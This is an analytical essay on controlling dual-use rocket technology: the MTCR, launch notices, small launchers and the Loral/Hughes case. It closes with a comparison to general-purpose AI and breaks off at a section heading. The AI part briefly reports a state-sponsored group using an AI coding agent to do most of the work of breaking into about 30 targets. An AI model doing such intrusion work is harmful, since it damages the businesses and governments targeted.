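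Argentina and Brazil both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and both had large debts, but only Argentina dismantled its main rocket project, the Condor II. Debt and democracy therefore can't fully explain that decision. American demands may be part of the explanation, but the Condor II, a missile financed by Iraq, was also very different from Brazil's project.

The people who know most about these decisions have reasons to slant their accounts. American officials like to claim credit for a cancelled missile. An engineer whose launcher is ten years late would rather blame foreign governments than his own management, so both the regime's supporters and its critics can exaggerate its effect. A government that gives in to pressure has reason to play down that effect and may say, as Botha did, that it made a business decision. The Brazilian cable is unusually useful because it was an internal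 document and listed both money and the MTCR as causes.

### What civilian programmes lost

There are few good figures for how much export controls harmed civilian space programmes. Brazil's launcher first flew about 12 years late and India's was delayed by up to 17 years, but domestic problems caused part of both delays. Putting a monetary value on either delay would require guessing how well the rocket would have worked and how many customers it would have found.

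Accounts differ on whether South Africa lost much by closing its launcher project. A businessman told the Wisconsin Project that his country had cancelled "a strong civil space program" and a planned joint venture with Brazil, and that many companies lost business. Houwteq, the launcher's main contractor, was soon almost defunct. If RAND was right about the market, however, closing the project saved South Africa money. But RAND was judging only whether the launcher could pay for itself, and governments also build launchers for independence and prestige.

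The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa Gives Up Nukes and Missiles; Now Gets High-Tech Imports* reports that South Africa gained better access to advanced technology in return, although Washington still barred arms sales to Armscor and its successor, Denel, because of an earlier smuggling case.

The controls hindered rocket builders much more than satellite users. Brazil put its first home-built data-collection satellite into orbit on an American rocket in February 1993, more than four years before the first launch of its own VLS launcher.

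## Can outsiders tell a launcher programme from a missile programme?

Outsiders can usually tell missiles from satellite launchers once both are in service. Judging a country that is still developing its rockets is much harder, because the two kinds of programme look most alike at that stage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two American political scientists, argue that how easily missiles could be told from launchers helped determine when the superpowers could limit their long-range missiles. Attempts failed in the 1960s, when missiles and launchers looked the same, and succeeded in the 1970s, when they no longer did. The history mostly supports their argument, but it covers only two countries with very large programmes. Some new commercial launchers may be making the two harder to tell apart again.

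### What makes a dual-use technology hard to limit

Almost every weapon has a civilian relative, so calling a technology dual-use says little about whether governments can limit its military side. Vaynman and Volpe therefore rate each technology on two scales. They call the first "distinguishability", meaning how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. They judge it by four attributes:

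- **Physical properties.** A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks.
- **Development path.** A government can hide a weapon more easily if its engineers use the same factories and methods as makers of the civilian product.
- **Deployment.** Armed forces may base and operate a machine in ways that civilians never would.
- **Speed of conversion.** If a civilian plant needs years to switch to weapons, other countries have years to notice.

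The other scale, "integration", measures how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Drones score high because they are cheap and do many jobs. Long-range rockets score low because they are expensive and have few uses besides launching satellites and carrying strategic warheads.

An agreement needs more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, because each side needs more information to be sure that the other isn't cheating and may have to ask for inspections. The technology's integration determines how much those inspections would reveal. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for one banned type may also learn the weak points of other drones and how many the country could build in a war. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little beyond nuclear technology. During talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967,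 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors, but they didn't mention any risk to the rest of their country's defences.

Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of the technologies changed over time, so the dataset has 29 episodes.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
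|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements faced few technical obstacles. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology and rockets before 1970. The record is mixed, and some agreements needed intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons. States reached almost no agreements. |

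Of the five cases with the worst prospects for arms control, a group that Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join, only one produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Only two cases support their claim that prospects are best when a technology has few uses and its civilian and military versions are easy to tell apart. These are space technology before 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970, so the claim depends heavily on whether Vaynman and Volpe have read the rocket history correctly.

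### The freeze of 1964 and the talks that followed

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed to a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the Americans wanted inspections of the space programmes as well. Each side would declare the factories that made its missiles and space boosters. It could build as many space boosters as it liked, but it would have to announce its production plans, give notice of every launch and let inspectors see the rocket beforehand. It would also have to explain what each booster was for, so that it couldn't stockpile boosters and later turn them into missiles.

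These demands made sense while both countries used the same boosters for satellites and warheads. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute the failure largely to the difficulty of telling launchers from missiles. That was probably one cause, but it is hard to show it was the main one. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections in general. It also expected to catch up with the United States soon, and a freeze would have kept it behind. The American papers that Vaynman and Volpe cite on inspecting space boosters date from December 1965 and March 1966, so officials may have worked out those details well after Johnson's first offer.

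American officials also had doubts about inspections. In July 1964 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that inspecting re-entry vehicles might reveal secrets about American warheads and the devices that help them get past missile defences. Officials concluded privately that inspecting this kind of factory was not in the American interest. This fits poorly with the theory. Inspections should have revealed little that mattered because long-range rockets had few uses, but the secrets of the missile itself were enough to put the Americans off. Vaynman and Volpe still count the episode as strong support. They predict that agreements on such technologies will be difficult but possible with inspections, which is loose enough to fit either result.

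By the early 1970s, satellite launchers and long-range missiles looked different. Launchers had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, and they still burned liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of support equipment. Long-range missiles stood in scattered underground silos. In a 1971 intelligence estimate, American analysts easily distinguished Soviet missiles from launchers. They explained that more "complicated" space missions had required the Soviet Union to develop new boosters and launch sites, separate from its missile force. At the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two governments signed their first limits on long-range missiles.

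The Americans also had better spy satellites by then, which helped them tell the two programmes apart. Vaynman and Volpe instead credit changes in the rockets themselves. They have a point, because American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 and still couldn't separate the programmes. But the Americans could infer a missile's purpose from its silo only if they could see the silo.

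Some of the progress also came from choosing to limit something easier to count. The 1964 plan would have covered production, the stage at which launchers and missiles are most alike. The 1972 agreement froze the numbers of missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and space programmes didn't use silos.

The best evidence for the theory comes from a different set of talks between the same two governments. Rockets were becoming easier to tell apart, but spacecraft were becoming harder, because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In 1978 and 1979 the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Those talks stalled, although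 the two governments signed a second SALT agreement on missiles in June 1979. General hostility can't explain why only the missile talks succeeded. However, the two governments may also have been keener to keep the option of anti-satellite weapons.

### Missiles that launch satellites

A retired missile that carries a satellite is difficult for any arms treaty to handle, because its owner could put a warhead back on it. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed both sides to launch satellites on the types of missile it limited. Those missiles and their launch sites remained subject to the treaty, so a government could not exempt a missile by giving it a peaceful payload.

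This rule depended on what the rocket was, not on its owner's plans for it. It was also much narrower than the 1964 proposal. Vaynman and Volpe note that START inspectors visited military sites but did not need access to civilian launcher factories or launches. Two countries that already had plenty of missiles could accept this because neither had much reason to build a secret force out of satellite launchers.

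Even a silo doesn't always indicate a weapon. In the 1990s and 2000s, Russia converted some silos for its R-36 missile to launch civilian satellites. The conversions were still visible from space because they added support equipment above ground.

### Smaller and newer programmes

The United States and the Soviet Union could afford to develop launchers and missiles largely in parallel, at separate factories. When they converted rockets, they turned missiles into launchers, which worried their rivals less than the reverse would have. A poorer country has more reason to use the same engineers and factories for both.

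Vaynman and Volpe recognize this problem. They see closer ties between the two kinds of programme in China, as well as in North Korea and Iran. They also point out that China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers. Mobile launchers used to be a reliable sign of a missile, because space programmes had no use for them.

They nevertheless rate long-range rockets as easy to tell apart for the whole period from 1970 to 2020, partly because observers have so far managed to separate civilian launches from military ones. A case from early 2022 supports their view. North Korea described rocket flights as tests for a spy satellite, but an analysis that March, cited by Brockmann and Raju (2022) in *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry*, identified them as the first launches of a large new ICBM. Observers can still be wrong at first, as American officials were in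 1998 when they described North Korea's failed satellite launch as a missile test.

The rating also depends most on how countries deploy their rockets, so it is little help with a country that has not deployed any long-range missiles. Analysts can identify a rocket as a satellite launcher without knowing what its builders will do next. They agree that Iran's Simorgh is a satellite launcher, for example, but disagree about how much time it would save Iran in building an ICBM.

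Export officials have a harder task than treaty negotiators because they usually see only parts. Vaynman and Volpe left components and production equipment out of their dataset because these are not weapons. In a quick rating of some excluded technologies, they judged that vacuum pumps and industrial manufacturing methods are widely used and that their civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Technologies with both traits have the worst prospects for agreement.

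The MTCR is weak evidence for their theory. They list it among the agreements that states reached once launchers and missiles had become easier to tell apart. But MTCR members apply the same export rules to both, so the regime doesn't depend on telling them apart.

### Launchers built for speed

Since about 2010, start-ups have entered the launch business, which governments and large defence firms used to dominate. Many are developing small launchers, which can put up to 2,000 kg into low orbit, or micro launchers, which can carry up to 500 kg. Satellites have become smaller and lighter, and their owners don't always want to wait years for spare room on a large rocket.

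Armed forces and satellite companies also want to replace a lost satellite quickly, so some firms are designing solid-fuel launchers that they can produce in series and store until needed. A crew could fire such a rocket from a truck, or ship it in a few standard containers and assemble it with little equipment. These designs reduce both the preparation time and the visible traces of a launch, SIPRI notes, and armed forces want much the same qualities in missiles.

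Judged by Vaynman and Volpe's attributes, these launchers look more like missiles in physical design and in how crews would deploy them. They might also be quicker to convert, since their builders have already dealt with storage and rapid firing. Brockmann and Raju consider some of them technically closer to medium- and intermediate-range missiles than earlier launchers were. Some companies are also developing capsules to bring cargo back from orbit. Brockmann and Raju describe these capsules as essentially a new type of targetable re-entry vehicle. Developing them could help a missile programme with re-entry, which ordinary satellite launches do not address.

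Many small launchers don't fit this description. Two that Brockmann and Raju mention, Rocket Lab's Electron and Orbex's Prime, use liquid oxygen, so crews can't keep them fuelled and ready for months. The worry applies mainly to solid-fuel and mobile designs.

Some small rockets also make suborbital flights, which reach space but fall back without entering orbit. Maire (2024), in *The Rise of Small Launchers*, calls such flights the best proof that a launcher can be converted into a missile, though he says the differences between the two rule out a simple, complete conversion. The flights are weaker evidence than he suggests, because following a missile's path is the easy part of a conversion.

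SIPRI argued in 2023 that analysts can still tell from a new rocket's engineering whether it is meant to be a launcher or a missile. The argument works well for traditional launchers but is weaker for newer ones, because a company may now choose solid fuel and mobility, once two of the clearest signs of a missile, for commercial reasons. Analysts would then have to rely more on other evidence, such as re-entry tests or military crews practising launches.

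Sometimes there may be no missile programme to find. Brockmann and Raju describe six ways in which a government could use its space industry to help build missiles. In four, it already has a missile programme, open or secret, and uses space companies or a space agency to obtain parts. In the other two, it has no missile programme yet but acquires engineers and factories that would let it start one later. Inspectors could visit every factory in such a country and find only civilian work. Brockmann and Raju accept that it is inherently difficult to prove a government's intent before it diverts something to a missile.

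A government is more likely to run a real space programme that also helps with missiles than to create a whole space programme just to hide a missile programme. Brockmann and Raju think a sham programme would probably cost too much to be worthwhile. A real programme's contribution to missiles is also harder to detect, because most of what the programme's staff say about their work is true.

### Who has the technology now

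SIPRI has tried to measure how far this industry has spread. In *The Expansion of the NewSpace Industry and Missile Technology Proliferation Risks*, Brockmann and Héau (2024) examined 84 countries and found more than 600 companies working on technology relevant to missiles. The countries were all 35 MTCR members, four that had formally promised to follow the MTCR's rules without joining, and 45 others.

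Brockmann and Héau counted any company whose products matched a type of item on the MTCR's control list, even if those products fell below the list's technical limits, so their figure of 600 is not a count of companies that could build a missile. The figure is also too low in some ways, because they left out companies founded before 2004 and didn't try to find every company in MTCR countries. The count is more useful for showing where the technology is than how dangerous it is.

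Of the 49 countries outside the MTCR, 27 had at least one such company. China had between 76 and 100, Israel had 11 to 15, and none of the others had more than ten. Eight of the 27 had neither missiles nor traditional satellite launchers, so their governments may have little experience of controlling this technology.

Complete launchers are much less widespread. As of October 2024, Brockmann and Héau counted 118 small- and micro-launcher projects in 28 countries, but only 21 involved a rocket already in operation. The total had hardly changed from less than a year earlier, when SIPRI counted about 117 projects in 26 countries.

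| | MTCR members | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with projects | 20 | 8 |
| Projects | 94 | 24 |
| Largest number in one country | 38 (United States) | 16 (China) |

China accounts for two-thirds of the small-launcher projects outside the MTCR. The other eight are spread over Iran, Israel, Malaysia, the Philippines, Romania, Singapore and Taiwan. All eight countries already had at least short-range missiles, so small launchers had not yet brought rockets to countries without missiles. Some projects are run by hobbyists with little money, and Maire expects only a few programmes to last.

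Failed or struggling launcher companies can be a risk too. When a company closes, it sells its equipment and its engineers look for other jobs, perhaps abroad. SIPRI thinks a missile builder is more likely to seek a particular technology that solves a problem than to use a whole commercial launcher as a crude weapon. The missile builder could approach a struggling company as a customer, or invest in it and ask to see its designs.

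### Where the controls have gaps

MTCR members already control complete small launchers. Even most micro launchers probably belong in Category I, but an official who relied on the satellite payload listed in a company's brochure could wrongly put one in Category II.

The gaps are larger for other goods and for knowledge. The MTCR list doesn't explicitly cover some newer production methods, such as 3D printing of metal parts and propellants. Governments can still stop such an export if they suspect that the buyer wants it for weapons of mass destruction, but a small company may not know enough about its customer to alert the authorities. Brockmann and Héau add that many start-ups have no export-control staff. Their engineers may share controlled designs with a foreign supplier or subsidiary without realizing that they need a licence.

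National laws also differ. Of the 27 countries outside the MTCR that had relevant companies, 16 had adopted some version of its control list. The MTCR's outreach had recently reached five of the eight non-member countries with small-launcher projects, but not Iran, the Philippines or Taiwan. Brockmann and Héau recommend that members contact more of these governments and consider admitting some of them, although they expect disagreements among members to keep most of them out.

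## What has been tried besides refusing exports?

Governments have also agreed to announce their launches, launched satellites for countries without rockets, and discussed wider bargains over missiles. Announcements make someone less likely to mistake a satellite launch for an attack, but they don't stop anyone building missiles. Launch services let a country have satellites without learning to build launchers. Know-how can still leak, as it did in the 1990s when American satellite makers helped China understand why its rockets had failed. The wider bargains might have achieved more, but states that already had missiles would have had to concede too much, and those that most wanted missiles would have gained too little.

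### Announcing launches in advance

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, which looks much the same whether the rocket carries a satellite or a warhead. The officers on duty have only minutes to decide which it is. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews.

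The Hague Code of Conduct is meant to make such announcements routine. MTCR members developed it within their own group and borrowed from other proposals of the time, according to Van Diepen's *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (2022). It opened with 93 states on 25 November 2002. Qatar became the 145th in March 2024 (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code*, 2026).

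Under the text reprinted in SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, states should give the same notice before a missile flight as before a satellite launch, stating the general class of rocket, the period in which it may fly, the launch area and the planned direction. Each state also makes a yearly declaration about its policies, its launch sites and the rockets it fired the year before. It may choose to invite foreign observers to its launch sites. The section on yearly declarations mentions only "expendable" launchers, so a literal reading would leave out reusable rockets, but the rule on advance notices isn't limited in this way.

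Countries that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct promise "maximum possible restraint" with missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and care when helping another country's launcher programme. The Code bans neither missiles nor launchers. Its commitments are not legally binding, and no inspectors check whether subscribers' declarations are accurate.

Barré and Maitre (2021), in *The HCoC and Space*, argue that notices matter more now that some old ways of telling launchers from missiles have become less reliable. A notice commits the government to a claim that others can check, though it can't prove what the rocket is for. If the government announces a satellite launch, foreign trackers can look for the satellite.

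Even the largest missile powers have sometimes failed to send launch notices. Russia stopped sending them to fellow subscribers when the Code had 128 members, and the United States wasn't fully complying either, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*. In May 2010 Washington promised to announce its civilian space launches and "the majority" of its long-range missile launches. Washington's note didn't list the missiles it left out, according to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*. The American missile analyst Dennis Gormley thought the Code could not become a serious non-proliferation instrument until both countries complied fully. He also criticized it for leaving out cruise missiles.

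China, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Pakistan remain outside the Code, and all five have long-range missiles. Brazil, an MTCR member, hasn't joined either. India stayed out in 2002 but subscribed in 2016, the year it joined the MTCR.

SIPRI counted at least 27 states with ballistic missiles in 2022, compared with 34 when the Hague Code of Conduct began, but the number of missile types in service had risen significantly. Little of either change can be attributed to the Code, because it doesn't define the restraint it calls for.

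### The dispute of August 2026

China fired a missile from a nuclear submarine into the Pacific on 6 July 2026. Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026) reported that the missile carried a dummy warhead and landed in the planned area. China told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea several hours beforehand, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). The United States complained that some of the countries concerned had received no notice and the others had received two hours at most.

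Outsiders disagreed about where the missile came down. Gulf News' *US, allies warn unannounced missile launches raise danger of deadly 'miscalculation'* put the landing area between the Solomon Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu, while Taiwanese sources put it about 300 km east of Tonga. The two locations are more than 1,000 km apart.

On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries responded at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. In the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), they asked all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of satellites, ICBMs and long-range submarine missiles, and to give ships and aircraft clear warnings. They requested the same four details as the Hague Code. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile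 Launches* (2026) notes that all 41 countries subscribe to the Code, which sets no deadline and doesn't firmly define which launches it covers.

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the statement the same day. China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) gives his main argument, that China hasn't joined the Code and so isn't bound by it. He called China's notice a goodwill gesture. He also accused the United States of double standards, saying it tests ICBMs more often than any other country, while China had conducted only three such tests. That number seems to include only the flights into the Pacific in 1980, 2024 and 2026.

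Li was right about the Code, but the 41 countries were asking China to accept a new commitment, not accusing it of breaking an old one. Crews need to keep clear of a falling missile whichever agreements China has joined. Li's point about the number of American tests does not address the complaint about short notice.

China has a reason to dislike long notice. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mitigating Miscalculation* reports that China has resisted a formal notification agreement with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. A day's warning would give American ships and aircraft time to move their sensors into position. The joint statement's claim that such notices "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs" was therefore too strong. But China already exchanges launch notices with Russia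 under a 2009 agreement, so it objects to sharing them with a rival rather than to notices in general.

### Launching satellites for others

Countries that only want to use satellites can buy launches abroad, which was the idea behind the offer to launch North Korea's satellites. This works well for them, but it leaves them dependent on whoever owns the rocket.

An offer to launch a country's satellites is more likely to keep the country from building its own rockets if the offer is hard to withdraw or restrict. In the 1970s, France and West Germany built a communications satellite, Symphonie, and needed an American rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if it remained experimental and didn't compete with Intelsat, the international satellite network in which the United States had the largest share. Symphonie flew on those terms in December 1974. The episode strengthened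 the French case for a European launcher, Ariane, which first flew five years later.

Prestige is harder to supply. In the volume Hayes edited, John Pike and Eric Stambler argued that states would give up building their own rockets only if they could share in the prestige of space. They suggested giving these states a part in the programmes of established space powers. This might satisfy a government that wants an astronaut or an instrument on a space station, but not one that wants its own rocket industry.

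### Guarding the hardware

Launching a rocket from another country gives the host's engineers a chance to study its technology. A technology safeguards agreement sets rules to prevent this. The United States signed one with Brazil in March 2019 for the Alcântara launch centre, and it came into force that December. Brazil's own attempts at launchers had been unsuccessful, but Alcântara was attractive because it lies close to the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket flying east about 0.46 km per second of speed.

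The agreement covers American rockets and satellites, and foreign ones with American parts. Brazil keeps ownership of the site, but it must set aside restricted areas that people can enter only with American authorization. American staff control access to the equipment at all times. The equipment arrives in sealed containers that Brazilian officials may not open, though they receive a written statement of the contents. The companies may not help Brazilians design, build or modify rockets or satellites unless the US government separately permits it. If a rocket crashes, Brazil must let Americans help recover the debris and must return it without studying or photographing it.

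Brazil may spend its earnings from launches on its space programme, but not on rockets in the MTCR's Category I, which includes almost any useful satellite launcher. An earlier version of the agreement, signed in 2000, set stricter limits on spending the money, and Brazil's Congress never approved it. Opponents saw the closed areas as a loss of sovereignty.

New Zealand is a better example of what such agreements can achieve. It signed one with the United States in 2016, and Rocket Lab, an American company with New Zealand roots, has since launched many satellites from the Mahia peninsula. New Zealand gained a space industry while the American technology stayed under American control. But New Zealand wasn't trying to build a missile, so its success is weak evidence of how well the rules would work against a host determined to build one.

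### What Loral and Hughes told China

The United States began letting American-made satellites fly on Chinese rockets in the late 1980s. China's launches were cheap, and American rockets were in short supply after the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Under safeguards agreements with China, American staff guarded the satellites, and Pentagon officials were supposed to monitor the work.

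In January 1995 a Long March 2E rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Hughes. Hughes engineers concluded that the fairing, the cover that protects a satellite on its way through the atmosphere, had failed under the force of the air. They discussed the fault with Chinese engineers and suggested how to fix it. The Commerce Department had approved the exchange, but the State Department later argued that Commerce had no authority to approve it.

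Another rocket, the first Long March 3B, veered off course on 15 February 1996 and hit a hillside about 22 seconds after lift-off. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. China officially reported six deaths in the area. Chinese engineers blamed a broken wire in the guidance platform, the instrument that tracks which way the rocket is pointing. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover the next launch, so Loral organized a committee of outside experts, including some from Hughes.

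The reviewers doubted the Chinese explanation because it didn't fit all the flight data. They urged the Chinese engineers to examine other parts of the platform, where the engineers eventually found the fault. Loral sent the committee's draft report to China in May 1996 without a State Department licence and told the department afterwards.

The Pentagon concluded in 1997 that the advice had harmed national security. A select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, agreed in a report released in May 1999. The report found that both companies had passed on know-how that could make Chinese missiles, as well as launchers, more reliable. The companies denied that they had helped China's missile programme. Scholars at Stanford University criticized the Cox report that December, arguing that it drew stronger conclusions than its evidence supported.

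There is good evidence that the advice helped the launchers. The American reviewers steered Chinese engineers away from a wrong diagnosis, and from late 1996 the Long March rockets flew for more than twelve years without a failed launch. China also overhauled its quality control in those years, so the advice doesn't account for all of the improvement. Any benefit to missiles is harder to trace. The strongest reason to expect one is that a method for finding faults in a launcher's guidance system also works on a missile's, even if the parts differ.

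Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges, without admitting or denying them. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

The hardware rules didn't prevent any of this because the important exchange took place in meetings and documents. The rules are also less effective after a crash. Loral's staff couldn't reach the Intelsat 708 crash site for several hours, and they never recovered the satellite's encryption boards, which the explosion may have destroyed.

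Congress responded in 1998 by moving communications satellites back under the State Department's stricter arms-export rules and requiring separate licences for advice given after a failed launch. Launches of American satellites in China soon ended. But a European manufacturer built satellites without controlled American parts and sent them to China for launch, so American companies also lost business because of the stricter rules.

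### Banning test flights

Proposals for a wider bargain would have restricted missiles themselves. One was a worldwide ban on missile flight tests, which Lora Lumpe of the Federation of American Scientists examined in the book edited by Hayes. Because other countries can detect test flights, this would be much easier to check than a ban on factories or drawings. Countries would also gradually lose confidence in missiles already in service.

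Satellite launches would be the main loophole in a ban on missile tests, since they test much of what a missile needs. Negotiators could require advance notice, let inspectors examine the payload and ban tests of re-entry vehicles. But they would still have to decide how to treat a launch that failed early, because a rocket that falls into the sea after two minutes may have been heading for orbit or for a test target.

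North Korea's pause in long-range tests from 1999 to 2006 was a test ban for a single country. The pause certainly deprived North Korea of flight data, but the failure of its next long-range rocket can't be attributed to the pause.

The established missile powers had little reason to accept a test ban that applied to everyone. The United States regularly fires old ICBMs to check that they still work, and it relies on confidence in them to deter attack. A ban would also have left newcomers with untested missiles, while the older powers kept designs they had tested many times.

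### Inspecting launchers

Another proposal was to let countries build launchers if inspectors could confirm that the launchers remained civilian, much as the IAEA checks nuclear plants. Brian Chow's 1993 RAND study, *Emerging National Space Launch Programs*, considered such safeguards along with the economics of new launchers. Inspectors could count stages and motors, look at each payload and watch for work on re-entry vehicles. A country might also promise not to stockpile rockets or put them on mobile launchers.

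Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because a bomb needs several kilograms of the right material and they can weigh a plant's uranium and compare the amount with its records. A rocket programme's most useful product is experience, which can't be measured this way. An inspector at one of India's PSLV launches could have confirmed that all six nine-tonne boosters burned up, but not that their makers would never use the same skills on the Agni missile. Inspections would be better at detecting a hidden stock of finished rockets than at preventing a country from learning to build them.

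The United States had already withdrawn an offer of this kind to South Africa, after Sokolski argued that inspectors would discover a conversion too late. Other established space powers would probably have resisted too. Joan Johnson-Freese, another contributor to Hayes's volume, expected them to dislike any treaty that relied on intrusive inspections, because countries treat rocket development as a national project.

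### Trading missiles for space and security

Hayes and his contributors also considered a fuller bargain called "Rockets for Peace", which would give states access to space if they gave up long-range missiles. Maxim Tarasenko thought Russia might support it because its underused space industry could sell the launches. Yanping Chen expected China to welcome joint space projects but reject tighter controls that might hurt its own industry. Hayes doubted that the bargain would attract the most determined missile builders, because a free satellite launch would not replace missiles that let them threaten their enemies' powerful allies.

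Russia proposed a similar plan in 1999, the Global Control System, which would have combined launch notices with help for states that renounced missiles, including access to space technology and promises of protection if they were attacked. Russia held meetings on the plan in Moscow in 2000 and 2001, but the United States did not support it. American officials preferred the code that MTCR members were already drafting, and they worried that a rival system would weaken the MTCR's export controls. The promise of protection was also hard to make credible, because a government that gave up its missiles would have had to trust the Security Council, where any permanent member could block help.

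The Hague Code adopted the least demanding part of these plans, the launch notices. It includes no security guarantees or promises of launches. When Russia subscribed in 2002, it called the Code "only the first step" towards a legally binding agreement on missiles, according to the Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference, The Hague, November 25-26*. At the same conference, John Bolton, the US under-secretary of state, reserved the right to launch missiles and satellites without notice in wartime. He also said that governments' willingness to comply mattered more than whether the Code was legally binding. Governments have still not negotiated the treaty Russia wanted.

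## How far does general-purpose AI resemble rockets?

General-purpose AI raises the same basic problem as rockets because it has both civilian and military uses, but it lacks most of the features that helped governments deal with that problem. A long-range rocket is expensive, has few uses and is visible to foreign satellites whenever it flies. An AI model has many uses, and its owner can copy it within an hour and run it out of sight. The computers used for the largest models are more like rockets, because they are expensive and hard to hide.

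A general-purpose AI model can do many civilian and military tasks, although nobody built it for any one of them. To train it, computers adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text or other data well. Engineers measure the amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). The finished numbers, called model weights, make up the model. A developer can later fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples to improve it at particular tasks.

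### Property by property

| | Long-range rockets | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do military and civilian versions look different? | Usually, once in service | Often not, because both can be the same model |
| Number of uses | Few | Very many |
| Who can build it? | States and companies with factories and test sites | Few can train a leading model, but many can adapt a published one |
| What can outsiders see? | Test flights and launches | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
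| Can the owner copy it? | Only by building another | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Time to turn it to military use | Usually years | From almost none to years, depending on the use |

Satellite launchers and ballistic missiles are harder to tell apart in development than in service. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Alan Hickey (2024), who wrote the paper at the AI company OpenAI, found a partly similar pattern in AI. He rated how easily an observer could tell military from civilian use at each stage of making and using a model. The rating was very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, and high for the hardware that a model works with. A military drone, for example, needs a small model that runs on board and reacts without delay, whereas an office assistant runs in a distant data centre. For planning or scientific research, however, an army and a company could use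 the same model, and the army would need nothing as conspicuous as a missile silo.

Long-range rockets have few uses besides launching satellites and carrying warheads. Hickey cites an estimate that software built on general-purpose AI could help with about half of the tasks in the economy. A government would lose far more by giving up this kind of AI than by giving up launchers, which are one part of a space industry, so it has less reason to accept limits on AI.

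Far fewer organizations can train a leading model than can use one. Hickey wrote in 2024 that every company producing the most advanced models was American. That lead looked less secure after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) judge R1 good enough to compete with leading American systems on many tasks. People who download such a model can run and fine-tune it without knowing how to train one, which makes it easier to acquire than a long-range rocket.

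Rockets and AI are also easiest to detect at opposite stages. A factory can build a missile indoors, but the missile then needs test flights that other countries can detect. With AI, Hickey thinks satellites and other sensors could pick up signs of a leading model being trained, because training uses so much electricity and water and gives off so much heat. The sensors would reveal a busy data centre, but not whether its owner was training a model for hospitals or for a navy. Running the finished model for one more user is much harder to detect.

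The sharpest difference is that an AI model can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, each a number stored in two bytes, would be a 2-terabyte file. It would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it in about 27 minutes. The compromise over India's cryogenic engine, which supplied finished stages without the know-how, worked because India could use each stage only once. A similar compromise would fail with model weights because the recipient, though still unable to train the next model, could make as many copies of this one as its computers could run.

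Turning a launcher into a missile usually takes years, mostly because of flight tests, but some civilian AI needs no conversion. In November 2025 Anthropic, another American AI company, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on businesses and governments. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about 30 targets, and roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. They disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section of their article containing these figures. Whatever the exact numbers, the group used a commercial product, not a military version of it.

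An army that wants a model to help control weapons, however, must test its reliability, connect it to existing equipment and train people to use it. Hickey expresses how much civilian progress carries over to military use as a conversion rate, *y*/*x*, where an improvement of *x* per cent in civilian ability brings an improvement of *y* per cent in military ability. A ratio near 1 would make the two kinds of progress almost impossible to separate. Hickey judged in 2024 that the ratio was still low. Military ability has no common unit, so the ratio is a way of thinking about the problem rather than a measurement. The ratio also varies by field, and the spying campaign suggests that it is much higher for breaking into computers than for steering a missile.

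### One model under two names

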